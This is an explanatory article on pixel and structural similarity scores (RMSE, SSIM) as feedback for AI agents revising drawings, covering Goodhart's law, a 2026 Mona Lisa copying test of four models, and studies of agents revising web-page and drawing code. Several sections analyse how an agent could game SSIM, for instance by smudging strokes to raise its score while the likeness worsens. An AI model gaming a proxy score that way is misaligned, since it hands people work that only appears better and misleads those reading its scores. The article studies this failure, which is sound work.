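# Pixel and structural similarity scores as feedback for an AI agent revising its own drawing

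## How a copied drawing is scored, and why a smudge can win

In a revision loop, an AI agent draws, receives feedback on the result and draws again. The agent is usually a large language model that can read images and call drawing tools, and a common task is to copy a given picture, called the reference image. A program can grade the copy by laying it over the original and measuring the difference. Most such programs report either the root mean squared error (RMSE) or the structural similarity index (SSIM). RMSE gives the typical size of the difference between corresponding pixels, so a lower value means a closer copy. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches, and reaches 1 when the two images are identical. Engineers adopted both to measure the damage that compression or noise does to a photograph. Freehand copies go wrong in other ways, and a blurred drawing can score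 better on both measures than a sharp one that a person would prefer. This may matter more in a revision loop than in a one-off grade, because an agent that receives the score can revise its drawing to improve it.

One turn of the loop has four steps. The agent first issues drawing commands, such as a batch of strokes with a colour, width and pressure. A program then renders all the commands so far into a grid of pixels. Next, the render is compared with the reference image, and the agent may receive a score or only see its updated canvas. Finally, the agent decides what to change and issues new commands. The startup TryAI built such a loop for a July 2026 test in which four models copied the Mona Lisa. TryAI's *"Drawing" the Mona Lisa with GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini, and Grok* (2026) describes tools to draw, erase and smudge, the last of which softened a rectangular region. The models also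 had a command that rendered the page, showed it to them and triggered an SSIM calculation.

### The two formulas

Let the reference image have pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the drawing $y_1, \dots, y_N$, each running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Then

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)^2}$$

Squaring gives large differences more weight, so one pixel that is wrong by 1 adds as much error as four pixels that are wrong by a half. Many papers instead report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which *Sparse-View Interpretable 3D Animal Behavior Representations for Neural Encoding and Decoding* (2026) writes as $10\log_{10}(M^2/\text{MSE})$, where $M$ is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the square of the RMSE. A higher PSNR is better, but it only rescales the same error, so it ranks any set of drawings the same way as RMSE.

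RMSE takes no account of how the pixels hang together. If someone shuffled the pixels of both images in the same way, the pictures would turn to confetti and the RMSE would not move. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed SSIM as a remedy, on the hypothesis that human vision is highly adapted to picking out structure. Their index takes a patch from the same place in each image and computes the two means $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, the two standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, which is positive when the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. From these it builds a luminance term, a contrast term and a structure term:

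$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}, \qquad c = \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{xy} + C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

The score for the patch is the product of the three. With the common choice $C_3 = C_2/2$, as *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) notes, the contrast and structure terms combine, which leaves

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

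The constants keep the fractions stable where a patch is nearly black or nearly flat. Wang and colleagues set $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of pixel values, so for values from 0 to 1 the constants are 0.0001 and 0.0009. They call these settings "somewhat arbitrary" and report that the results hardly depend on them. An 11-by-11-pixel window slides across the image, and a bell-shaped weighting gives the pixels near its centre more influence. The picture's score is the plain average over all window positions. Papers in 2026 still use the same window.

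SSIM is averaged over windows, and a window that is flat white in both images scores exactly 1. If the lines of a sparse drawing reach only a tenth of the windows, a blank page therefore scores about 0.90. A fine copy of a different picture can get the same score, so SSIM is mostly useful only for comparing copies of the same reference image.

*Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical review of the index, lists further quirks. Near black, the luminance term is so touchy that a black patch scores almost zero against a patch of very dark grey, while pale greys that differ visibly can score close to 1. Programs often convert colour images to grey before the calculation, and then two plainly different colours of equal lightness count as a match. The review also stresses how much SSIM has in common with the error it was meant to replace. Within a patch, as it reports from work by Horé and Ziou,

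$$\text{MSE} = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 - 2\sigma_{xy} + (\mu_x-\mu_y)^2$$

If the two patches have the same average brightness and the small constants are left out, a line of algebra turns this into

$$1 - \text{SSIM} = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

SSIM is squared error measured relative to the contrast in the two patches, so the same error lowers the score more in a smooth patch of sky than in a detailed patch of leaves. But SSIM still depends on squared error, so a blurry drawing can score too well.

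### Eight pixels

A row of eight pixels is enough to show the weakness. In the reference image, the fourth pixel is black and the other seven are white, like a thin pencil line in cross-section. One copy has the black pixel in fifth place instead, another is blank, and a third has a mid-grey smear over the fourth and fifth pixels. The SSIM values are calculated over the whole row as a single window, with every pixel weighted equally.

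| | Pixel values | RMSE (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference image | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Line one place off | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | −0.14 |
| Blank paper | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Grey smear | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Both scores put the smear first and the misplaced line last. Even blank paper beats the line.

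RMSE counts the misplaced line twice, once where the line should be and once where it was drawn, so the mean squared error is 2/8 = 0.25. Blank paper is wrong in only one pixel, which gives 1/8 = 0.125. The smear is also wrong in two pixels, but by only half as much in each. Each squared error is therefore 0.25, and the mean is 0.5/8 = 0.0625.

SSIM gives the same ranking for different reasons. The misplaced line has the right average brightness and contrast, so its luminance and contrast terms are both 1. But it is light where the reference is dark and dark where the reference is light, so the covariance is slightly negative (−0.0156), which makes the structure term and the whole score negative. Blank paper has no contrast, and its contrast term of 0.008 reduces its score to almost zero. The smear has the right average brightness and is half dark in the right place. Its contrast term is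 0.92 and its structure term is 0.66, which gives a score of 0.60.

The scores here don't depend on how far the line is from its correct place. A line in eighth place gets the same −0.14 and 0.50 as a line in fifth. So an agent gets no reward for moving a stroke from four pixels off to one pixel off, but it improves its score by erasing the stroke.

Suppose a drawing contains many such lines, each in its own window, and the agent puts a share $p$ of them in exactly the right place and the rest one pixel to the right. Crisp lines then have a mean squared error of $0.25(1-p)$, against 0.0625 for smears, so they score better on RMSE only if more than 75% of them are exact to the pixel. On average SSIM the threshold is lower, about 65%, which is a point in SSIM's favour, but that is still hard to reach with freehand strokes on a canvas hundreds of pixels wide.

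It matters whether a smear outscores a slightly displaced mark only when the pixels are large enough to see. A viewer can see a smear the width of an eyelid, but on a dense screen at arm's length, a single grey pixel and a slightly displaced black one may look alike, and then it doesn't matter which scores higher. In an extreme example from *Understanding SSIM*, a fine black-and-white checkerboard and a flat mid-grey can be indistinguishable to a viewer, yet their SSIM is 0.0036.

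### The same effect in real pictures

Blurring an accurate picture lowers its SSIM considerably, so SSIM does not reward blur as such. Wang and colleagues damaged a photograph of boats in five ways, adjusting each to give nearly the same mean squared error. RMSE therefore scores all five copies nearly the same. SSIM was 0.99 for the copy with a uniform change of brightness, 0.92 for the one with stretched contrast, 0.77 for the one with specks of noise, and only 0.71 for the blurred one.

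Whether a blur raises or lowers the score depends on what it replaces. The SSIM formula assumes that the two patches "have been aligned with each other", as Wang and colleagues put it, and they tested it against human opinion only on aligned images. Viewers rated 344 compressed photographs, and SSIM predicted their ratings better than three rival measures did. Compression can ruin a photograph, but it doesn't move the objects in it. The result is therefore good evidence about damaged photographs, but it provides very little evidence about a drawing in which the nose is six pixels too far left.

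A small displacement lowers the SSIM of a sharp image more than that of a blurred one. Juvonen, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-grid parameter choice method with application to image deblurring*, shifted 230 photographs by half a pixel in each direction and computed the SSIM between each photograph and its shifted twin. The scores dropped markedly for the sharp photographs but stayed much closer to 1 when the photographs were smoothed first. (A half-pixel shift needs some interpolation between neighbouring pixels, which probably softens a sharp photograph a little, so displacement may not account for the whole loss.) In a smooth image each pixel resembles its neighbours, so a slight shift changes little. *Elastic3D* (2025), a paper on converting ordinary video to stereo, found that PSNR and SSIM both fell steeply when the picture moved sideways by a few pixels with its texture intact,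 whereas a modified PSNR that searches along the row for the best-matching patch held up for shifts of around 13 pixels.

A similar case to the eight-pixel example, but with real images, comes from satellite work. In *SPACE-SET*, Lee, Do and Kim (2026) trained a model to turn radar images of the ground into pictures resembling aerial photographs. They smudged its output for two scenes by averaging neighbouring pixels, and scored the output before and after. SSIM and PSNR rose in both scenes. In one, SSIM rose from 0.397 to 0.526 even though the parallel strips of a field became harder to tell apart. DISTS, a perceptual score that compares features from a trained vision network and on which lower is closer, worsened from 0.198 to 0.341. Two scenes are a small sample, and the researchers chose them to illustrate this effect. DISTS is also a computed score, so these figures don't come from human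 viewers. Still, the conditions fit the explanation. Radar images and photographs of the same place seldom line up exactly, so the model has to guess where an edge falls, and a misplaced edge is penalised less if it is blurred than if it is sharp.

### Comparing embeddings instead of pixels

An obvious alternative to comparing pixels is to compare embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers a vision model uses to represent an image. Two such models are DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled photographs, and CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions. Embedding similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the embeddings $a$ and $b$ of two images, $\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

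Wang and colleagues note that SSIM's structure term is the cosine between two lists of pixel values, each with its average subtracted. Embedding similarity also uses a cosine, but compares numbers that a vision model produces from each image. The hope is that these numbers stay nearly the same when a line moves by one pixel and change when the line dissolves. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) gave early support to that hope. It compared features from deep networks with PSNR and SSIM on a large set of human judgements of likeness. The deep features agreed with people much more often, though no agent had tuned the pictures to the score.

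### Proxies and Goodhart's law

That last condition causes trouble for any score. A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for the quality people care about. SSIM and embedding similarity are both proxies for likeness. Goodhart's law is the observation that proxies tend to fail under pressure, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him as saying that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

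*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) expresses the idea mathematically as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal, $M$ is the proxy and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between them. Optimising the proxy means keeping only cases where $M$ exceeds a rising threshold. A high $M$ can come from a high $G$ or a high $\xi$, and it is impossible to tell which from $M$ alone. The paper distinguishes four outcomes. With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. In the benign case, the proxy stops being informative at the top of its range, but the goal keeps rising. In the weak case, the goal stops short of its maximum, and in the strong case, it falls to its minimum as the proxy rises.

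In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that whether pushing a proxy higher helps or harms the goal depends largely on the tail of the discrepancy between them, meaning how often the discrepancy is very large. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that pushing the proxy remains useful so long as the goal has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the discrepancy's tail grows heavier by comparison. For a drawing, the question is whether big gains in score come more readily from better likeness, which takes many accurate strokes, or from something else, such as smudging a whole rectangle with one command.

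These theorems apply only partly to SSIM, however, because they describe what happens as the proxy goes towards its extreme, and the extreme of SSIM is harmless. SSIM equals 1 only when the copy is identical to the reference image, so the proxy and the goal agree at the maximum. The problem occurs in the middle of the range, where making a rough copy either more accurate or vaguer can raise its score. Agents that draw with simulated pencils work in that range all the time.

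### Three ways a loop can go wrong

Scores and quality can diverge in more than one direction, but people who see a revision loop make a drawing worse tend to call every kind of divergence Goodhart's law. The eight pixels are enough to distinguish the cases.

Suppose the agent has drawn the crisp line one place off and then smudges it. SSIM rises from −0.14 to 0.60, even though the line is gone. This is proxy over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stops rising or falls. Of the three cases, Goodhart's law describes only this one. In a log of scores, this failure looks like success because the curve goes up.

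Suppose instead that the agent has the line exactly right and accidentally erases it in a later revision. SSIM drops from 1 to 0.01, which correctly reflects that the drawing is worse. This is lost ground, meaning that the run ends with a lower score and a worse drawing than it had reached earlier. The fault lies in the editing, or in the lack of a way to return to an earlier version.

Suppose the agent starts from the smear and replaces it with a crisp line one place off. Anyone who wanted a line would call that progress, but SSIM falls from 0.60 to −0.14. Lee and colleagues found a milder example when they fine-tuned a coarser version of their model to produce its picture in one step. DISTS improved slightly, from 0.238 to 0.232, while SSIM worsened slightly, from 0.341 to 0.335.

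Distinguishing these problems matters because a fix for one can make another worse. A keep-best rule, which discards any revision that doesn't score higher than the best version so far, prevents lost ground almost by definition. It doesn't help with proxy over-optimisation, where every harmful revision raises the score, and when an improvement doesn't raise the score, the rule discards the better drawing. A better score would help with over-optimisation and missed improvements, but not with an agent that wrecks good work and cannot undo it.

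A falling score can mean that the drawing got worse or that it improved in a way the score missed, and the scores alone cannot show which. IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) reports that all eight scored runs in TryAI's test ended below their mid-run peaks. This rules out only the possibility that SSIM kept rising to the end while the pictures got worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which studies programs that learn by trial and reward, measures the damage as the drop in true reward from its peak to the end of optimisation. It can do this because the experimenters defined the true reward themselves. Nobody has such a formula for a good likeness of the Mona Lisa. The substitute is a held-out judge, a person or a separate score that assesses the drawings but gives the agent no feedback during the work. The judge has to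 assess versions from the middle of the run as well as the last one.

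## Four models copy the Mona Lisa, July 2026

TryAI gave a blank page and a set of simulated coloured pencils to four models that can read images: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model made seven drawings. Two were copies, of the Mona Lisa and Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, and five followed written prompts: an old fisherman's weathered face, an orange and purple sunset at sea, a red rose in Rembrandt lighting, a tabby cat asleep on a windowsill, and the inside of a cabin with a fire burning. SSIM needs a reference image, so only the eight copies have scores. TryAI judged the prompted drawings by eye and also gave its opinion of the copies.

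TryAI warns that the tasks "are not objective tests of model capability" and describes them as deliberately open-ended. It also tried several open-weight models but found none usable, and some returned a blank canvas.

### The tools and the scoring

The models had ten commands. Three set the pencil's colour, tip width and pressure, and a fourth drew a batch of strokes, lines, outlines or dots. No command filled an area with colour, so a model had to build up a dark sky in layers, as a person would with real pencils. Smudge and erase each acted on a whole region, and another command cleared the page. A planning command let the model think without changing the page. The last two let it look again at the reference image or at its own canvas.

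None of the ten restores an earlier version of the drawing. Erasing a bad stroke also removes any good work beneath it, and nothing reverses a smudge. An agent could clear the page and repeat its old commands up to the point it preferred, if it still had a record of them. But Gemini averaged 73 steps per drawing, so this would be slow, and the agent would first have to identify the best version.

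The software shrinks the drawing and the reference image to 256 by 256 pixels and scores the copy each time the model looks at its canvas, according to *四大AI手搓蒙娜丽莎！8次临摹，最像那版全被自己改没了* (2026), a news report on the test from the Chinese web portal NetEase (网易). The Mona Lisa is 53 cm wide, so if the reference image showed the whole panel, one pixel covers about 2 mm of it. The smallest drawing errors disappear at that scale, but an eye placed a centimetre too far to the left is still about five pixels out, and SSIM can penalise it in the same way as the misplaced line in the eight-pixel example.

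### Four ways of working

TryAI set all four models to high reasoning effort, but the models used the pencils very differently. The table combines NetEase's figures for all seven drawings with TryAI's order of preference.

| Model | Cost of seven drawings | Average time per drawing | Average steps per drawing | TryAI's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $7.74 | 6.2 minutes | 29 | First |
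| Claude Fable 5 | $160.58 | 12.5 minutes | 54 | Second |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | $12.87 | 6.9 minutes | 73 | Third |
| Grok 4.5 | $9.21 | 4.8 minutes | 99 | Fourth |

Sol set colour, width and pressure inside its drawing commands and never called the separate commands for them. Of its 223 calls, 52% put marks on the page. Grok made 1,349 calls, 65% of which adjusted the pencil. Fable smudged 123 times over its seven drawings and stopped to look at the result an average of 15.6 times per drawing, compared with six for Sol.

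TryAI liked Sol's rose and *Starry Night* best, and thought Sol handled detail better than the others in nearly every picture except the fisherman. TryAI ranked Gemini well above Grok, though Gemini 3.6 Flash is a lighter model than the other three. IBM reports that TryAI called Grok's finished drawings "basically garbage".

TryAI judged Sol's pictures better than Fable's, although Sol checked its work only six times per drawing and Fable checked 15.6 times. This doesn't show that checking does harm, because Sol may simply draw better.

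### How the scores moved

SSIM scores fell for all eight copies. IBM gives details for two. Gemini looked at its Mona Lisa 22 times, and its score peaked at about the fifth look and declined over the remaining 17. Fable looked at its copy 27 times, and its score was essentially flat after the fifth. TryAI concluded that the models "kept editing past their own best performance".

The figures for Gemini's decline come from a weaker source, an AI-written news summary called *Four AI Models Attempt to Draw the Mona Lisa and Other Artworks* (2026). It gives a peak score of 0.449 and a final score of 0.337. If these are right, Gemini lost a quarter of its best score. The summary also describes 0.449 as the highest peak for the Mona Lisa. If that means the highest of the four models, Gemini's best score was higher than Sol's, even though TryAI preferred Sol's drawings. This is only weak evidence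 that SSIM and TryAI's judgment differ, because TryAI judged the finished drawings, and Gemini's score had dropped a long way by then.

A run can easily end below its best score by chance. If each revision moved the score up or down at random, with equal probability, a run with six looks would end on its best score about one time in four, and a run with 22 looks about one time in eight. All eight runs would miss their best about 10% of the time with six looks each, and about 35% of the time with 22. The fact that all eight did miss it is therefore reasonable evidence that the scores were not climbing steadily, but poor evidence that the revisions did damage. The size of the fall is a better sign of damage, and of the two runs that IBM describes, only Gemini's had a large fall.

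In their headlines, IBM writes that the models "kept making it worse", and 网易 writes that they revised away the version that most resembled the original. Both assume the canvas with the highest SSIM was the best copy. TryAI's preferences cannot confirm this because they cover only the finished drawings.

### Whether the models saw their scores

In a discussion of the test on the forum Hacker News, two commenters offered different explanations for the falling scores. One said that feeding SSIM and RMSE back to the model makes its art worse, and that the cosine similarity between DINOv2 embeddings would probably give much better results. The other believed that TryAI had told the models to aim for a high SSIM, and found it interesting that many of them drifted downwards anyway. They suspected that the models got stuck because they could not go back to an earlier version. They added that coding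 agents seemed to have the same habit of writing more code to fix a problem they had created, when they could have removed the broken part.

The first explanation works only if the models received the scores. According to 网易, the model does not receive its score by default and has to judge its canvas by looking at it. The word "default" suggests that a user can turn the feedback on, but it is unclear whether TryAI did so for the eight copies, or whether its instructions mentioned a score. TryAI says the viewing command lets the model see the current page, and mentions the scoring only as something that happens at the same time.

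If TryAI kept the default, the first explanation is wrong about this test, because SSIM can't have degraded drawings made by a model that received no SSIM scores. Replacing it with DINOv2 similarity would have changed the published scores but not the drawings. If TryAI turned the feedback on, the explanation is possible, and the pattern of scores can help test it.

### What each explanation predicts

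At least five explanations are possible, and they differ in how SSIM should change during the run, which canvas a person should prefer, and what would fix the problem.

| Explanation | Expected course of SSIM | Which canvas a person should prefer | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models chased the score at the expense of the picture | Rises to the end | An earlier one | Hiding or replacing the score |
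| The score missed real improvements | Peaks early, then falls | The finished one | Grading with a better score |
| The models could not go back | Drops after a damaging edit and stays low | The one with the peak score | An undo command |
| The models could not see the damage | Drifts down | The one with the peak score | A reliable outside judge |
| The models did not know when to stop | Levels off and wobbles | Little to choose between them | A limit on revisions |

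#### Chasing the score

Proxy over-optimisation is the explanation that fits the scores least well. A model that successfully exploited SSIM's weaknesses would have finished with its score at or near its peak, but Gemini's SSIM fell for most of the run and Fable's stayed level.

The use of the smudge tool is also evidence against this explanation. Smudging is the obvious way to exploit SSIM with these pencils, and Fable smudged about 18 times per drawing, yet its Mona Lisa showed no measurable gain after the fifth look. Fable may have done most of its smudging on other drawings, or used it for the soft shading the painting is famous for, which is hardly cheating. Still, heavy smudging did not produce the steady climb that this explanation requires.

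The models also had little opportunity to exploit the score. Even with the feedback on, Gemini would have received only 22 readings in the whole run, each covering a batch of changes, so it would have been hard to tell which change had helped. One commenter was surprised that no model wrote a program to search for the strokes that best matched the painting, but the models could not have done so because none of their ten commands runs code.

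Two weaker versions of the explanation are still possible. First, over-optimisation could have happened early, while the scores were still rising. Gemini's canvas at 0.449 may have been a soft brown blur that scored well because it had little detail to get wrong. Second, showing the score could do harm even if the model never raised it. A model given a low score, such as 0.4, may keep revising a drawing that it would otherwise have left alone. In that case, switching to DINOv2 similarity would not help, because a low score from a better measure might prompt the same revisions. Comparing runs with and without a visible score would reveal this effect, and hiding the score would remove it.

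#### Missed improvements

The early peak is also consistent with Gemini's drawing improving while its SSIM score fell. People copying a portrait often block in the large areas first and add the eyes, mouth and fingers later. If Gemini worked in that order, its fifth canvas had roughly the right tones in roughly the right places but few sharp lines. Each feature it added afterwards would have made the picture more recognizable as a woman, but a sharp feature a few pixels out of place can score worse than the vague patch it replaces.

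The fall is small enough to fit this explanation. Gemini's SSIM fell by 0.112 in total, slightly less than Lee and colleagues gained by blurring one of their satellite images. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because satellite images differ from pencil portraits.

Several commenters thought the drawings resembled the work of children or beginners, who tend to draw their idea of a thing instead of the light and shade in front of them. A model that draws this way adds the outline of an eye where an eye would usually be. If the outline is out of place, SSIM falls, whether or not a person likes the addition.

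No direct evidence supports this account, because it depends on what the middle canvases looked like. But it predicts the early peak and long decline in the scores, and those scores are the main evidence that Gemini ruined its drawing.

#### No way back

The tools had no undo command, regardless of what the models saw, which explains why a mistake would last. If a model smudges the mouth by accident, it has to redraw the mouth, and the second attempt may be worse than the first. Without a spare copy, every revision puts the good version at risk.

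But this explains only why damage lasts, not why the model caused it or carried on afterwards. An undo command also doesn't help an agent that hasn't noticed anything wrong. Unless Gemini could see the scores, it would have had to notice for itself that its fifth version was better than its tenth. If it could see them, it could have undone any change that lowered its score, which amounts to a keep-best rule.

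Knowing whether the score fell suddenly or gradually would help explain the decline. Damage from a few bad edits should appear as sudden drops, each following an erasure or a smudge. A gradual decline over 17 looks would suggest many small misjudgements, or many small improvements that did not raise the SSIM score. IBM's description of Gemini's run suggests a gradual decline, but it summarises the whole series of scores in one sentence and may leave out sudden drops.

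#### Poor eyesight

A model that misreads its own canvas will confidently make bad corrections. TryAI suspected something like this of Grok. According to 网易, TryAI would not yet trust Grok to understand or judge visual output reliably.

If the main problem is that the agent sees images poorly, the first commenter's advice to drop SSIM is risky. An agent that can't tell whether its last edit helped may do better with a flawed external score than with none. DINOv2 similarity might then be a real improvement, because the agent would need the best external score available. It would still need a way to act on that score, and the simplest would be to undo an edit that made the score worse.

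The same commenter suggested showing the model its canvas automatically after every drawing command. That would help if the trouble comes from drawing too long without looking, but the available figures give little evidence of this. Sol averaged almost five steps per look, and Fable about three and a half. Gemini looked at its Mona Lisa 22 times and averaged 73 steps per drawing, which suggests a look every three or four steps. This estimate is rough because it compares looks from one drawing with average steps across seven. Gemini therefore probably looked about as often as Fable, yet its score fell by a quarter while Fable's held level.

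#### No reason to stop

The SSIM of Fable's Mona Lisa levelled off by the fifth look, but Fable continued for another 22. A flat curve with small fluctuations will usually end slightly below its highest point, so the result can be explained without a corrupting effect from the score or any serious damage to the drawing. One commenter described Fable's result as a stopping problem. Fable's drawings cost about $23 each, and on this evidence a limit of five looks would have given the same SSIM for much less money.

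Although SSIM stayed flat, those 22 looks may have improved the colours, which many versions of SSIM ignore, or the fine lines that disappear when the software shrinks the canvas. If so, a person would prefer the finished picture, and the extra expense wasn't wasted. IBM quotes TryAI's view that "more reviewing did not translate into a better finish", which may be based on the scores, the look of the drawings, or both.

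The explanation may differ among the eight runs. For Fable's Mona Lisa, the evidence suggests that the model failed to stop revising. For Gemini's, it leaves open whether the model spoiled a good drawing or improved a vague one. Of the five explanations, the claim that SSIM led the models to make worse pictures has the least support, because it depends on feedback that the software does not provide by default and on a rise in the score that did not occur.

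### The missing comparisons

The prompted drawings are the closest thing in the test to a control group, because they had no reference image from which the software could calculate an SSIM score. If feedback had been ruining the copies, the models should have done noticeably better with the prompts, but TryAI's preferences don't show this. Its two favourites were Sol's *Starry Night*, which had a score, and Sol's rose, which did not. But inventing a rose and copying a famous painting are different tasks, and a model could be better at one for reasons unrelated to feedback. The test has no pair of copies that differ only in whether the model could see its score.

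It also has only one run for each model and picture. All eight runs showed a fall, but they were single attempts by four models at two pictures, so none of them repeats another. Another commenter objected that such results mean little without repeats, particularly in a task where each step builds on the last. A model could get lucky with its first outline, or make an early mistake that spoils the rest. The commenter also doubted that identical instructions make the comparison fair, because the wording may suit one model better than another.

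TryAI's ranking is an informal opinion from the people who built the test. They presumably knew which model had made each drawing, and perhaps what each had cost, which could have biased them. Such bias matters more when the gap between drawings is narrow, and it matters little for a gap as wide as the one between Sol and Grok.

The easiest useful check would need no new drawings, because TryAI has put its software and transcripts online. If the transcripts record every command, anyone could rebuild each canvas as it stood at its highest SSIM score and show it beside the finished version to people who don't know which is which. If the viewers had no preference, the chance that the earlier canvas would win all eight pairs, or that the finished one would, is 1 in 128. Eight wins for the earlier canvases would mean that the models had spoiled their work, while eight for the finished ones would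 mean that SSIM had ranked every pair wrongly.

Settling the rest would take new runs, with several attempts at each combination of score visible or hidden and undo command present or absent. If the first commenter is right, hiding the score should produce better drawings with or without the undo command. If the second is right, adding the undo command should help even when the score is hidden. If it helps only when the score is visible, the models can't recognise their own best work just by looking at it.

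## Drawing agents that revise by looking, with no similarity score

Other researchers have run revision loops without a similarity score, and these can serve as the comparison that TryAI's test lacked. If the score makes agents spoil their work, drawings should improve steadily in these loops. In some they do, but in many they barely improve or get worse. The comparison with TryAI's test is loose, because most of these agents draw by writing code and several work from a written prompt instead of a reference image.

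### GPT-6 Astra, blind and sighted

*How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (Zhou, Ban and colleagues, October 2026) directly tested whether seeing its own drawing helps an agent. The paper introduced AgentDrawBench, a set of 200 written prompts that range from photographic scenes to diagrams. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew each one by writing JavaScript programs that paint onto a canvas. In the standard run, Astra saw its canvas after every turn. In the blind run, it learned whether its code had worked but never saw the picture.

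The researchers judged the drawings in two ways. For structural fidelity, each prompt has a checklist of questions about the objects, counts, positions and text the drawing should contain. A model that can read images answers yes, no or unclear to each question, and the score is the share of yes answers. For the win rate, a model picks the better of two drawings of the same prompt, then picks again with their positions swapped. A drawing wins only if the model picks it both times. If the picks differ, the drawings tie and each gets half a win, so a 50% win rate means no overall preference. Both measures use automated, held-out judges.

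Astra reached 83.0% structural fidelity without seeing its canvas and 85.6% when it could see it, a difference of about one more yes in every 38 questions. Zhou and colleagues then gave Astra four times the budget and up to 48 responses per drawing, compared with 12 in the standard run. If Astra declared a drawing finished too early, the software prompted it to keep refining the same canvas. Fidelity rose to 86.8%, but the longer runs had a win rate of only 50.5% against the standard ones, or two more wins than losses if all 200 comparisons were valid.

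Chance could account for some of these gains. If a prompt's checklist score typically shifts by 20 points between attempts, the average over 200 prompts would shift by about 1.4 points by chance. On that assumption, the 2.6-point gain from looking is probably real, but the 1.2-point gain from the larger budget may not be.

Astra had plenty of room to improve, since its pictures of people and other organic subjects beat those of GPT-image-1, an older OpenAI image generator, only 6% of the time. But the checklist mostly tests whether the right things are present, and an agent that writes code can often get those right without looking. In one run, for example, Astra measured the width of a headline in two fonts before drawing it. Looking may matter more for anatomy, light and texture, but the published comparison of blind and sighted drawing covers only the checklist.

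Astra also copied reference images in simulated ink, charcoal, watercolour and oil paint. It looked at the reference and its own canvas, and worked from broad shapes towards local detail. Working in that order could lower SSIM even as the picture improves. Zhou and colleagues assessed these copies only by eye, so there are no scores to show whether similarity to the reference peaked before any copy was finished.

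### Web-page copies that peak early

A decline like the one in TryAI's test can happen without a similarity score. In *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote code to reproduce screenshots of web pages. After each draft, the model compared its page with the screenshot, criticised the page and revised the code. A separate judge rated every version from 0 to 100 for likeness to the screenshot.

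GPT-5.2 revised its pages 15 times. On Design2Code, a standard collection of web pages, its average score stayed below that of the first draft in every round and was 2.73 points lower in the last. GPT-5.4 gained 0.76 points in the first round but finished 1.82 points below its first draft. On another collection, GPT-5.4 was 2.15 points above its first draft by the second round but 0.20 below it by the end, while GPT-5.2 finished slightly above its own first draft.

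The judge was GPT-5.2 as well. As a judge it preferred its first drafts, and as an agent it kept replacing them with versions that it would rate lower. This suggests that it could recognise the better copy when asked to rate one, but did not use that ability to decide when to stop or go back. (A model's rating of its own work is weaker evidence than a person's, but a bias towards its own style should affect the drafts and the revisions alike.)

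Xiong and colleagues attribute the damage to the way web pages are built. A change to one rule can shift the whole layout, so a model that fixes one fault often creates others. In their example, an attempt to move a grey bar to the right part of the page changed the bar's length and the scale of the page. To address this, they have the model list possible repairs, choose one, and keep a record of those it has already tried. The table shows average scores on Design2Code for five models.

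| Model | First draft | After ten free revisions | After ten single repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 | 83.9 | 87.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.3 | 73.6 | 75.0 |

Free revision helped the models with the weakest first drafts and hurt those with the best, because poor drafts have obvious faults to fix and good drafts have more that a change can spoil. With single repairs, all five models scored higher than on their first drafts, although GPT-5.2 still fell slightly on a second measure, the average of ratings for five visual aspects.

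The parts of a pencil drawing depend on each other less than those of a web page, because a new stroke in one corner doesn't move the strokes in another. TryAI's smudge and erase tools worked on whole regions, though, so they carried a similar risk of changing other parts of the drawing.

### Scores that leave out the failures

Small models can fail in a more basic way, by revising a drawing into a file that no longer opens. *Evaluating Constrained Iterative Refinement for Scalable Vector Graphics Generation with Off-the-Shelf VLMs* (Perlman, Beetham and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on copying images as SVG, a format that describes a picture in code as a list of shapes, paths and colours. The models saw a render of their work after each step but received no similarity score.

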